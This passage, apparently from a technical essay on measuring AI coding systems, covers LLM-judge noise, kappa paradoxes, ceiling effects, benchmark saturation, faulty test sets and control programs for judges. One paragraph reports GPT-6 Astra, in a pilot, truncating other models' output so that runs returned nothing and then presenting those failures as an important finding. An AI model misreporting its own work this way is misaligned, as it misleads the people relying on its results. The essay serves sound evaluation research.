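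Pairwise grading also favored the answer shown first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. This advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so subtracting a constant would not correct it. Anand collected 53 win-rate improvements from published papers, with a median of 7.0 points. Order alone could therefore produce a larger gain than the typical published one if an evaluation always put the new system first.

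### How far Anand's results apply

Anand also found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points on the 0–5 scale. All 17 were below the full benchmark's minimum detectable difference of 0.54, but that threshold may be too high for some of them. It comes from a general rubric and the nine-judge panel, and it assumes that the two systems differ as much as two systems picked at random from the study. An improved version of a model may share most of the traits that raised or lowered the original's scores from a given judge, in which case more of that judge's preference cancels out when the two are compared.

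The results also provide little direct evidence about programming projects. The prompts were general requests to chatbots, and although MT-Bench includes some coding questions, no judge had to read a codebase or run a program. The judges gave one overall score, whereas many code rubrics have separate criteria. A detailed rubric could leave less room for personal preference, but long programs give judges more to disagree about. The formulas still apply to code, but the sizes of the components have to be estimated from a study of code.

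Counting each combination of model and prompt configuration as a system also overstates how well the benchmarks separate models. When Anand counted each of the 14 models as one system instead, the nine-judge ceiling for MT-Bench fell from 0.600 to 0.404. The Arena-Hard figures come from only 17 prompts, and a length limit cut off about 15 percent of all answers.

The advantage of adding judges over repeating runs probably does carry over, because it follows from the formula. Adding a judge reduces both the system-by-judge component and the residual, whereas repeating a run with the same judge reduces only the residual. For MT-Bench, the best use of 120 gradings per system was 30 prompts, four judges and one run each. For 1,080 gradings, it was 108 prompts, ten judges and one run each.

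This works only if the judges are different models. When Anand added a second copy of a judge through another provider, it produced at most 5 percent as much disagreement as different current models did.

Several judges can be used without adding gradings if they take turns. With five gradings per question for each model, Zhu and colleagues found that a single judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did 51 percent of the time. When five judges took turns grading new answers, this fell to 20 percent. The comparison used the panel's average as the standard, so a preference shared by all five judges would not have counted as an error.

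### The word counters

The word-counting comparison has only one task, so its result applies only to that task. The system-by-task effect is then part of the difference being measured, and the relative error variance has two terms:

*σ*²(*δ*) = *σ*²ₛⱼ/*n*ⱼ + *σ*²ₑ/(*n*ⱼ*n*ᵣ)

Suppose the system-by-judge component is 0.04 and the residual is 0.09 on the ten-point scale. These figures are invented but not pessimistic. Anand's nine-judge results for MT-Bench imply a system-by-judge component of about 0.12 on a ten-point scale. A residual of 0.09 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.30. Yagubyan's judges had a standard deviation of about 0.60 on a single score, which would fall to 0.35 in the weighted total if the errors on the four criteria were independent.

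| Judges | Runs per judge | Error variance | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.130 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.040 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.019 | 0.39 |

The gap of 0.15 is far below all three values, so none of these designs can show that A is better than B. With one judge, the comparison still depends on that judge's preferences, no matter how many runs are made.

The third design uses 15 gradings per program. If each came from a different judge, the minimum detectable difference would fall to 0.26, which is still too large. Detecting a difference of 0.15 would take 20 judges with five runs each, or 45 judges with one run each. Few evaluators could find that many good judges with independent preferences.

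An agent-written rubric would add a further component to the error, for the variation between rubrics that Gerek and colleagues measured.

### Different programs from the same system

These figures describe only two programs. Someone choosing between the systems that wrote them also needs to know how much each system's programs would vary if it received the same request again. Grading program A a hundred times would not show this, because the code is the same each time.

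In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured this variation on one automatically scored task. Coding agents had to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The score was the probability that the final program would rank a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen on-time one. The researchers ran six combinations of agent software and language model 52 times each, with the same instructions and computing budget.

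Rerunning a delivered program changed its score by no more than about 0.0002. Scores varied much more among programs from the same combination of agent and model, with a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, excluding programs that broke the task's rules. The average scores of the six combinations had a range of only 0.0095. With three programs from each of two agents using the same model, the worse agent scored higher 28 to 44 percent of the time. Detecting the largest gap between agents using the same model would have required 39 to 113 programs from each agent, depending on the model.

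This is only one task, but other studies have found similar variation on many tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times in each of twelve configurations on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each configuration, the best and worst pass rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Individual tasks were much less predictable. An agent using the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of the tasks on average, but an estimated 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts and only 15.5 percent in all five.

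How much scores vary between repeated attempts depends on the system and the task. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 for different models on a code benchmark, which suggests that differences between attempts at the same task account for 5 to 41 percent of the variation in scores. On MT-Bench's short chatbot questions, Zhu and colleagues found that the variance between repeated answers was 0.27 for Qwen and almost zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

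Wang (2025) reports in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, when two models are compared, the variation among a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, a typical comparison of two models on the same questions can detect a difference as small as 8 percentage points with one answer per question. Averaging many answers per question lowers the detectable difference to between 2 and 4 points.

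For the word counters, let *σ*²ₚ be the variance between programs that one system writes for the same request, and *n*ₚ the number of programs from each system. The error variance becomes

*σ*²(*δ*) = *σ*²ₚ/*n*ₚ + *σ*²ₛⱼ/*n*ⱼ + *σ*²ₑ/(*n*ₚ*n*ⱼ*n*ᵣ)

The table uses an invented *σ*²ₚ of 0.10, a standard deviation of about 0.32 points.

| Programs per system | Judges | Runs per judge | Gradings per system | Minimum detectable difference |
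|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 15 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 60 | 0.39 |

The design that could detect a gap of 0.39 between two particular programs can detect a gap between the systems only if it is at least 0.96. Spreading the same 15 gradings over five programs lowers that minimum to 0.55. With one program per system, even perfect grading could not detect a gap smaller than 0.88.

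Anand's main experiment used one answer per system and prompt, so it could not measure this variation separately. The variation is included in the system-by-task effect and, where judges react differently to a particular answer, in the three-way effect.

### Consistent verdicts that are wrong

A generalizability study needs at least two judges. Several older statistics need only one judge and one round of grading, but Zhu (2026) examined three of them in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* and found that none measures the judge.

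The best known is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, a measure of internal consistency for yes-or-no criteria. It is high when programs that meet one criterion also tend to meet the others. For *K* criteria, it is

KR-20 = *K*/(*K* − 1) × (1 − Σ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)/*s*²)

where *p*ₖ is the share of programs that the judge passes on criterion *k*, and *s*² is the variance of the programs' total scores.

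Suppose a judge grades many programs on four criteria. Half of the programs have confident comments, and the judge passes those on every criterion and fails the others on every criterion. Each *p*ₖ is 0.5, so the sum of *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ) is 4 × 0.25, or 1. The totals are all 4 or 0, so their variance is 4. KR-20 is then 4/3 × (1 − 1/4), or 1, the highest possible value. But if the comments are unrelated to quality and the programs meet half of the criteria, half of the verdicts are wrong. KR-20 is still 1 because the judge repeats the same mistake across the criteria, and the coefficient counts that as agreement between them.

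Zhu tested KR-20 on short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten facts. The answers were assembled from prepared sentences, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge, returned usable verdicts on 180 answers and got 4.7 percent of the verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. The same number of errors scattered at random would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.470, but the judge's errors tended to cluster in the same answers, which raised it back to almost the correct value.

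The coefficient also depends heavily on what is being graded. In simulations with the same error rate, it rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied in quality. Even a perfect judge can therefore get a low value, especially if the criteria cover unrelated properties. For example, a program's documentation may have little to do with how it handles missing files.

The other two statistics, the dependability index and the Livingston–Lewis estimate, don't measure how often a judge's pass or fail decision is correct. With a pass mark of five facts out of ten, Haiku made the right decision on 92.8 percent of the answers. Its dependability index, which compares squared distances from the pass mark, was 0.60. Its Livingston–Lewis estimate was 0.81, lower than 92.8 percent because the method treats the ten facts as a sample from a longer list and counts the chance variation from that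 sampling as error. Even the correct verdicts scored 0.54 on the index and 0.78 on the estimate.

Using several judges shows where they disagree, but a mistake they all make still looks like a real difference between systems. Anand compared model judges with three experts on an older collection of news summaries. Going from 10 articles and one judge to 50 articles and nine judges raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959. The rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and the judges remained poor at identifying the experts' top three systems.

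Finding shared mistakes requires some verdicts known to be correct. Checked against such verdicts in Zhu's test, Haiku credited answers with 10.4 percent of the facts they lacked but rejected only 0.1 percent of the facts they contained. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of Haiku's 85 errors, so the checklist's author can see which lines to rewrite.

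## What a trivial program can and cannot show

Counting the words in a file is easy for a current coding model. Programs A, B, C and D all got full marks for correctness, and most other word counters written by such models would too. Researchers call this bunching of scores near the maximum a ceiling effect. It hides differences between systems, because a program that barely meets the requirements gets the same score as one that far exceeds them.

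An attempt at a trivial task uses few resources, and a person can check the finished program in a few minutes. An evaluator can therefore run hundreds of attempts, which partly makes up for how little each one shows.

### How much one attempt shows

Suppose that each attempt either passes or fails. A simple form of the Rasch model, which also served to estimate the severity of model judges, relates the probability of a pass, *p*, to the system's skill *θ* and the task's difficulty *δ*:

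log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *δ*

Statisticians measure how much one result narrows down the skill by its Fisher information. This is the squared rate at which *p* changes with *θ*, divided by the variance of the result. In this model the rate of change is *p*(1 − *p*), and so is the variance, so the information is

(*p*(1 − *p*))² / (*p*(1 − *p*)) = *p*(1 − *p*)

| Pass rate | Information per attempt | Attempts that equal one attempt at a 50% pass rate |
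|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.1600 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.0900 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |

The formula is symmetrical, so a task that 99 percent of attempts fail is as uninformative as one that 99 percent pass. A rubric can help on such hard tasks by giving partial credit, as it did for the failing patches in the repository-grounded study.

To see what this means for a comparison, suppose that one system passes an easy task 99 percent of the time and another passes it 97 percent of the time. The number of attempts that each system needs is about

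*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. Here *n* is about 765. According to the Rasch model, the same two systems would pass a harder task about 75 and 50 percent of the time, and 53 attempts each would be enough.

Results vary less near the ceiling than in the middle of the range, where detecting a two-point gap, from 50 to 52 percent, would take about 9,800 attempts. Easy tasks are uninformative because, as tasks get easier, the gap between systems shrinks even faster than the noise. The figure of 53 also assumes that a system's advantage is the same size on every task, which is often untrue.

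### Why accurate graders can have a kappa of zero

Easy tasks also make it hard to tell how good the graders are. Suppose two graders each pass 98 of 100 word counters and fail different ones. They agree on 96 percent of the programs, but two graders who each passed 98 percent at random would be expected to agree on 96.08 percent (0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02). Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about −0.02.

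| Programs that both graders failed | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 98% | 0.49 |
| 0 | 96% | −0.02 |

Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. With so few failures, kappa depends almost entirely on two or three programs, and one changed verdict can move it by about 0.5.

Careful graders can still have a kappa near zero. If each grader gets 2 percent of verdicts wrong at random and every program is sound, the graders' expected agreement is about 96 percent. This is exactly what chance would produce, so kappa is zero. If half the programs are faulty, the same graders still agree on about 96 percent, but chance agreement is only 50 percent and kappa is 0.92.

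The 96 percent agreement on the easy set is no better as evidence. A grader who passed every program without reading it would agree with either of the two graders 98 percent of the time. Publishing the counts lets readers see that the graders failed four programs in total, and that no program was failed by both. To find out whether graders can recognise faults, an evaluator has to give them faulty programs, preferably with mistakes that real systems have made, since planted bugs can be much easier to find.

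### Rare failures

Systems that both seem perfect on a trivial task may still fail at different rates. If a system fails with probability *q*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 20 attempts, this is close to 3/*n*.

| Attempts without a failure | Failure rate may still be as high as | Chance of this record if the true failure rate is 1% |
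|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 97% |
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Below 0.01% |

Twenty successes in twenty attempts are weak evidence of reliability. A system that fails one time in ten would still succeed in all twenty about 12 percent of the time.

Many benchmarks give models far fewer attempts. Ruby on Rails (2026), a project that maintains software for building websites, gives each model three attempts per task in its coding benchmark, which it describes as a compromise between running time and accuracy. Claude Fable completed about 95 percent of the tasks in preliminary runs but did worse in the official run, and the project attributed this to bad luck.

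Three attempts can still expose a serious weakness. Claude Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task written like a security report, while Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the same report. If Fable 5's failure rate were below 37 percent, three failures in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time.

On an easy task, one failure is much more informative than one success. Suppose an evaluator doesn't know whether a system fails 1 percent or 10 percent of the time. A success multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by only 1.1 (0.99/0.90), while a failure multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by 10 (0.10/0.01). It would take about 24 successes to cancel out one failure.

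All these calculations treat the attempts as independent, which is nearly true when the system is asked for a new program each time. A thousand runs of one finished program on the same file are not independent attempts, because an ordinary word counter gives the same answer every time.

### What still varies between working programs

Choosing inputs deliberately can reveal faults faster than running many tests on random ones. If a program crashes on every empty file, and one file in a thousand is empty, an evaluator can find the crash by testing one empty file, but would probably need hundreds of files if they were picked at random.

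Evidence from other easy tasks supports looking for particular kinds of case in which models fail. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found that mistakes on simple questions could follow a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85 percent of the time. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up an answer that was already a whole number. In one problem, a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, and the model said 738. It made this mistake in 20 percent of similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

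These models are now old, and none of the questions involved code. The same approach would work for word counters, tested on files that are empty, very large, in an unusual character encoding, or full of hyphens and apostrophes. The tests should accept any sensible response, because the request did not mention these cases. If the user would never have such files, failing on them matters little.

Working programs also differ in how they are written. Each task in the Ruby on Rails benchmark has a Rails feature that an ideal solution would use. A handwritten replacement can pass the checks, but it would give other Rails developers more code to maintain. The best model, Fable 5.1, used the intended feature in only 41 percent of cases, and earlier models used it in 8 to 35 percent.

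A test of the word counts would also miss unrequested additions. One system might return 20 lines of code, and another might add a chart, a settings file and a command for exporting the results. Some users would welcome these features and others would have to remove them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a similar problem in graphic design. Claude Fable 5.1 was given many examples of the house style at the research group Epoch AI, but it produced a cluttered chart with too much information. A human designer with the same task made a simple one.

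Length and cost have no maximum score, so they can separate programs that tie on everything else. Counting lines also gives the same result every time. But a program may be shorter only because it lacks error messages, so an evaluator has to explain why length matters.

Cost is easier to interpret. If a system charges *c* per attempt and passes with probability *p*, a user who notices each failure and retries pays an average of *c*/*p* per success. At equal prices, a system with a 97 percent pass rate costs about 2 percent more per success than one with 99 percent, so a 10 percent price difference would matter more than the difference in reliability. If the user doesn't notice failures, the harm from a wrong result may matter more than either.

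Adding such criteria to a rubric is risky because, when every program gets full marks for correctness, correctness has an effective weight of zero and minor criteria decide the ranking. In the word-counting rubric, one point for documentation is worth 0.15, which is A's lead over B. If a grader gave A's documentation an 8 instead of a 9, the two programs would tie. The headline score would measure comments and formatting while still looking like a measure of programming ability.

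### Choosing between programs with tied scores

Two programs can get the same score because they are equally good or because the grader uses too few scores to separate them. In CodeJudgeBench, when judges scored programs separately, about half the pairs of one correct and one incorrect program tied. Asking the grader to compare two programs directly may reveal some of the differences that separate scoring misses.

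The best evidence for this comes from chatbot answers, not code. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The scale ran from 0 to 100, but GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. Two ordinary answers to the same prompt tied 66.5 percent of the time. Using the scores to pick the best of four answers worked 31.6 percent of the time, not much better than choosing at random.

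The usual check, which compares scores across all the answers, gave a correlation of 0.47 between this judge's scores and the reference scores that came with the data. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. About three quarters of the variation in the judge's scores was between prompts. Likewise, a judge that correctly gives word counters higher scores than compilers may be unable to tell which of two word counters is better.

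Landesberg then had the same judge compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly, with the option of declaring a tie.

| Measure | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct choices, counting a tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible improvement | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In the last row, 0 means choosing at random and 100 percent means always choosing the better answer. In 3,662 pairs, the judge had given both answers the same score although the reference scores differed. When it compared the answers directly, it named a winner in 97.9 percent of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5 percent. Accuracy rose from 66.3 percent when the difference in quality was small to 94.1 percent when it was large. The judge could therefore detect many differences that its scores did not show.

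These figures overstate the benefit for close comparisons. In 500 of the pairs, one answer was deliberately unhelpful, which made the choice easy. The gains were also less consistent when the judge had to find the best of four answers with a limited number of calls.

Direct comparison can also lead a judge to report differences that don't exist. Landesberg's counts imply that the judge named a winner in at least 240 pairs with equal reference scores. Two word counters are more likely to be equally good than two long chatbot answers, so a judge that almost never declares a tie could confidently rank them on trivial details. An evaluator can check for this by including some pairs of identical programs. If the judge usually picks a winner in those pairs, its other narrow preferences deserve little trust.

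### Faulty tests and labels near the top

Grading mistakes matter more as real failures become rarer. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 5 percent of sound programs and passes half of the faulty ones.

| Programs that are really sound | Programs that the grader fails | Share of those failures that are grading mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27.5% | 9% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 47% |
| 99% | 5.45% | 91% |

With this grader, a recorded failure in the earlier example makes the higher failure rate only about 1.7 times as likely, instead of ten times. Someone has to check each failure by hand before it counts as evidence, which is practical on an easy task because there are few failures.

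Vendrow and colleagues measured how many of the apparent model errors on 15 older benchmarks came from faulty questions or answer keys. The benchmarks covered subjects such as school mathematics, logic and reading, but not programming. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected it by hand if at least one model got it wrong. They then corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. A perfect score should be possible on the cleaned sets, which they call platinum benchmarks.

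On eight of the 14 benchmarks where errors could be compared before and after cleaning, faults in the benchmark had caused more than half of the models' errors. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, cleaning reduced the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3, so faults had caused 77 percent of the errors. On GSM8K, which has slightly harder school problems, the average fell from 10.1 to 5.2, or by 48 percent. The proportion was far lower on some other benchmarks, including 5 percent for high-school mathematics.

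Bad questions did not explain all the remaining errors, though. Each of the 24 models got at least one of the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions wrong, which a score of 95 percent on the original questions could not have shown. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

The cleaning method can miss faults too, because nobody inspects a question if every model happens to give the same wrong answer as the key. Near the top of the scale, a higher score can even mean more wrong answers. If 5 percent of the answer keys are wrong, a system that always answers correctly scores 95 percent, and a system can score 97 percent only by matching some of the wrong keys.

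Coding benchmarks have the same problem even when their tasks are difficult. OpenAI estimated from its two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. The main faults were tests that checked too little or were over-specified, task descriptions that left out requirements a programmer could not reasonably infer, and descriptions that pointed towards the wrong behaviour. The project's original tests often cause such trouble because developers wrote them to check one particular change, not every possible solution.

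The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 27.4 percent of the tasks are broken, as the agent-assisted review found, only 72.6 percent are sound, so a model that passes 80.3 percent must have passed more than a quarter of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be deserved, since a programmer can guess an unstated detail correctly. Others may come from tests that check too little or from memorizing the published fix. Any of these could also contribute to a further rise in the pass rate, as could better programming.

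The share of broken tasks is uncertain. Both reviews covered only the tasks that the automated filter had flagged, so they could not find faults in the rest. The agents and the engineers also disagreed on the type of fault in about a quarter of cases, but "not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on any flagged task. OpenAI has now withdrawn its earlier recommendation that developers use SWE-Bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified, in which it had also found serious faults.

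### How common saturation is

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best systems and their scores are close to the highest it seems to allow. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text-based benchmarks, including some for code. They compared the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, *s*₁ and *s*₅, with an estimate of its standard error:

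SE = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*)

where *n* is the number of test items. The saturation index is

*S* = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE)²)

The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. The researchers classed 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

The usual standard error divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues chose to use √*n* in the first formula to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating. For a benchmark with 164 tasks, the size of HumanEval, scores of 99 and 97 percent give an index of 0.88 with √*n* and only 0.19 with *n*, so the same gap can count as high or low saturation. When they switched from √*n* to *n*, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18 percent remained in the same one of five bands. The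 finding that nearly half are saturated is therefore much less certain than the finding that some are more saturated than others.

Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because its formula includes the number of items, *n*. With scores of 99 and 97 percent, increasing *n* from 164 to 10,000 lowers the index from 0.88 to 0.36. Age had a modest effect. Saturation was high in 43 percent of benchmarks from the past two years and 55 percent of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance.

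The study also tested common ideas about how to keep a benchmark useful. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than those with a fixed set of answers. Keeping test items secret made no clear difference either, but only four benchmarks had secret items. The 40 benchmarks with known quality problems were more saturated than the other 20. They were also almost two years older on average, so the study cannot show whether faulty items cause saturation or people have had more time to find faults in the older benchmarks.

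Saturation can be good news. If the tests are sound and every system passes, the systems can do the task, and a user who needs only word counters can choose the cheapest. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the best systems score about the same, but well below the maximum. A new kind of model may later score well above them.

### General skill or fit to one task

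A result on one task reflects both a system's general quality and its particular strength on that task. More attempts at the same task would make the result more precise but could not separate the two. Word counting is a common exercise, so a system's training data may contain many solutions, and the system may reproduce one of them. Another system might write a better program for a less familiar request.

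Systems that score about the same on one benchmark often differ on another. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compiles scores up to March 2026. The five best models on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 percentage points of each other, but their scores on a set of graduate-level science questions spanned 9.1 points.

Averaging many benchmarks avoids dependence on one task, but the average can hide the tasks on which a lower-scoring model is better. Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single capabilities index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164.

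Epoch AI also tests models on work its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version, which had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and interactive data tools. Each model got about as much background information as a new employee would and attempted each task once, without human help. The score was the share of rubric items the work met, and only 100 percent meant Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent.

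That tie does not show that the two models were equally good. If the gap between two models varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, their averages over 11 tasks must differ by about 13 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Most of the tasks were not programming tasks, and one of the two models might do better than the other on another organisation's work.

Newer versions did not meet the standard for employees either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that all six models it covers fell short, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the capabilities index. A top score on the index therefore shows that a model is ahead of the others, but not that its work is good enough to use.

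Hong and colleagues warn that the October score of 65 percent may mostly reflect the easier items, a problem that can arise in any rubric with easy criteria. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra capped the tested models' output at so short a length that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A report with that error can still earn points for its structure and clear charts, even though its conclusion is unreliable.

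Epoch AI removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable one on the first attempt most of the time. Such a task adds little to a comparison of leading models, but it can still help check new versions. If a later model often fails to make the chart, something has probably gone wrong with the model or the test.

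## Testing whether a difference between systems is real

An evaluator who wants to know whether one system writes better programs than another has to separate a real lead from one that the rubric, the graders or chance produced. Much of that work comes before the grading:

1. Write the rubric, set the weights and choose the tasks before seeing any results. Decide how many programs to grade and how large a gap would matter.
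2. Give both systems the same tasks, and have each system write several programs for every task.
3. Remove anything that names the systems, and shuffle the programs.
4. Have the same graders grade every program, with some control programs mixed in. If models do the grading, use several different ones.
5. Repeat some of the gradings to measure how much the verdicts vary.
6. For each task, subtract one system's average score from the other's.
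7. Report the average of these differences with an interval.

Fixing the number of programs in advance matters as much as fixing the weights. An evaluator who checks the scores after every batch and stops once one system's lead looks convincing will find false differences more often than the stated 5 percent of the time.

Suppose systems A and B each attempt eight tasks, and A's score minus B's is 0.4, −0.1, 0.3, 0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.0 points. The average difference is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.29, so the standard error is 0.29/√8, or 0.10. With eight values, the 95 percent interval extends 2.36 standard errors on either side of the average, from −0.04 to 0.44. A scored higher on average, but the interval includes zero, so the systems could still be equally good.

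Subtracting one system's score from the other's on each task removes differences in task difficulty. If each system's scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 across tasks because some tasks were harder, an analysis that ignored the pairing would have a margin of error of 1.6 points instead of 0.24.

### Why 100 gradings are not 100 programs

Repeated gradings of one program share whatever is good or bad about that program. Suppose a judge grades five programs from one system 20 times each, and the variances are those of the word-counting example, 0.10 between programs and 0.09 between gradings. Treating the results as 100 independent programs gives a standard error of √(0.19/100), or 0.04. But only the grading noise averages out over all 100 scores, and the correct figure is

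√(0.10/5 + 0.09/100) = 0.14

The 100 scores give about as much information as one score each from nine different programs. An evaluator who overlooks this will report many chance differences as real.

Programs written for the same task also tend to resemble each other. The bootstrap, which calculates an interval by repeatedly resampling the data, accounts for this if it draws whole tasks with all their programs and gradings. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the same principle to reviews of scientific papers. A model compared 65,704 pairs of review items, and the researchers calculated their intervals by resampling the 82 papers rather than the individual pairs.

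### Control programs

A control program is one whose correct treatment the evaluator already knows. The simplest control is to enter one system's programs twice, under two names. Both copies deserve the same score, so any difference between their scores is a grading error. A stricter control is to enter two separate batches of programs from the same system, which adds variation between programs. Over many such trials, the procedure should report a difference only about 5 percent of the time.

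Neither version of the test can show whether a judge prefers one system's style, because both entries have the same style. A judge could also pass by giving every program the same score. In one study in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), the judging setup passed every test with identical answers but failed both strict tests of whether the scores were useful.

An evaluator can check that graders notice faults by planting one, such as making a word counter crash on an empty file. To check that graders ignore irrelevant changes, the evaluator can rename variables or reword comments. The evaluator can also enter reference solutions under a hidden name, like any other system's programs, to see whether the rubric and graders accept work already known to be sound. METR's maintainers reviewed merged human patches for a similar reason.

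RAND has published software that creates such controls for model judges, described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). The software can change an answer's layout, wording or length, rewrite it so that it deserves the opposite verdict, or resubmit it unchanged. It can also write new answers for each level of a rating scale, and edit the record of an agent's work to violate or satisfy the rubric. A person can review every altered item before the judge sees it.

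The researchers tried the tests on four judges, using ten original answers from each of three benchmarks. Two benchmarks concern harmful requests, and the third, PERSUADE, consists of school essays. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected verdict or score, averaged over all four.

| Test | HarmBench | FORTRESS | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copies | 68% | 83% | 38% |
| Three changes of layout | 50–62% | 73–83% | 35–53% |
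| Different wording | 72% | 58% | 60% |
| Longer version | 77% | 65% | 43% |
| Rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict | 63% | 50% | not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes of layout disturb judges more than changes of wording, but the results on unchanged copies make this less certain. A judge that misjudged the original will probably misjudge a reformatted copy too, so the results for layout changes should be compared with those for unchanged copies, in the first row. On PERSUADE, the judges did better on two of the three layout changes than on the unchanged copies. On HarmBench, they did 6 to 18 points worse on the layout changes, but ten answers are too few to establish a gap of that size.

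Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 of the 32 edited agent records correctly, but their mix of errors differed. Claude missed 5 of the 16 planted violations and wrongly rejected 1 of the 16 acceptable records, whereas Gemini missed 2 and wrongly rejected 4.

None of the four benchmarks tests the grading of code, which needs more careful controls. Extra indentation is harmless in an essay but can stop a Python program from running. An evaluator should run the tests on every rewrite meant to be harmless before using it. A judge that misses planted bugs is unsuitable, but one that catches them may still miss models' real mistakes, which are harder to find.

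### Comparing a judge with people

Grades from people are a more realistic check, because they can cover the programs that the systems wrote. In *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,800 code-completion tasks in six programming languages. Besides running tests, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash score five completions per task for relevance and helpfulness, on a combined scale from 0 to 10. Gemini was not told which model had written the code.

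Three annotators independently scored 450 of the completions. Their intraclass correlation was 0.76, and the rank correlation between their average and the judge's score was 0.81. The judge's score differed from the annotators' by more than two points in 50 cases. It scored 31 of these too high, of which 19 had subtle logical errors and 12 had unrequested code. It scored the other 19 too low. Thirteen of those involved comments or documentation, where it graded the level of detail more strictly than the annotators did, and 6 used unusual but correct constructions.

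This is fairly good agreement, but the published results show signs of a problem that the check did not catch. Mistral Medium 3.5 passed none of the C# tests, and its C# completions had a similarity of 0.00 to the reference code, which suggests that they were empty or malformed. The judge still gave them an average score of 9.26. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed about 45 percent of the tests in both C++ and JavaScript, but the judge gave it 9.70 in one language and 5.42 in the other.

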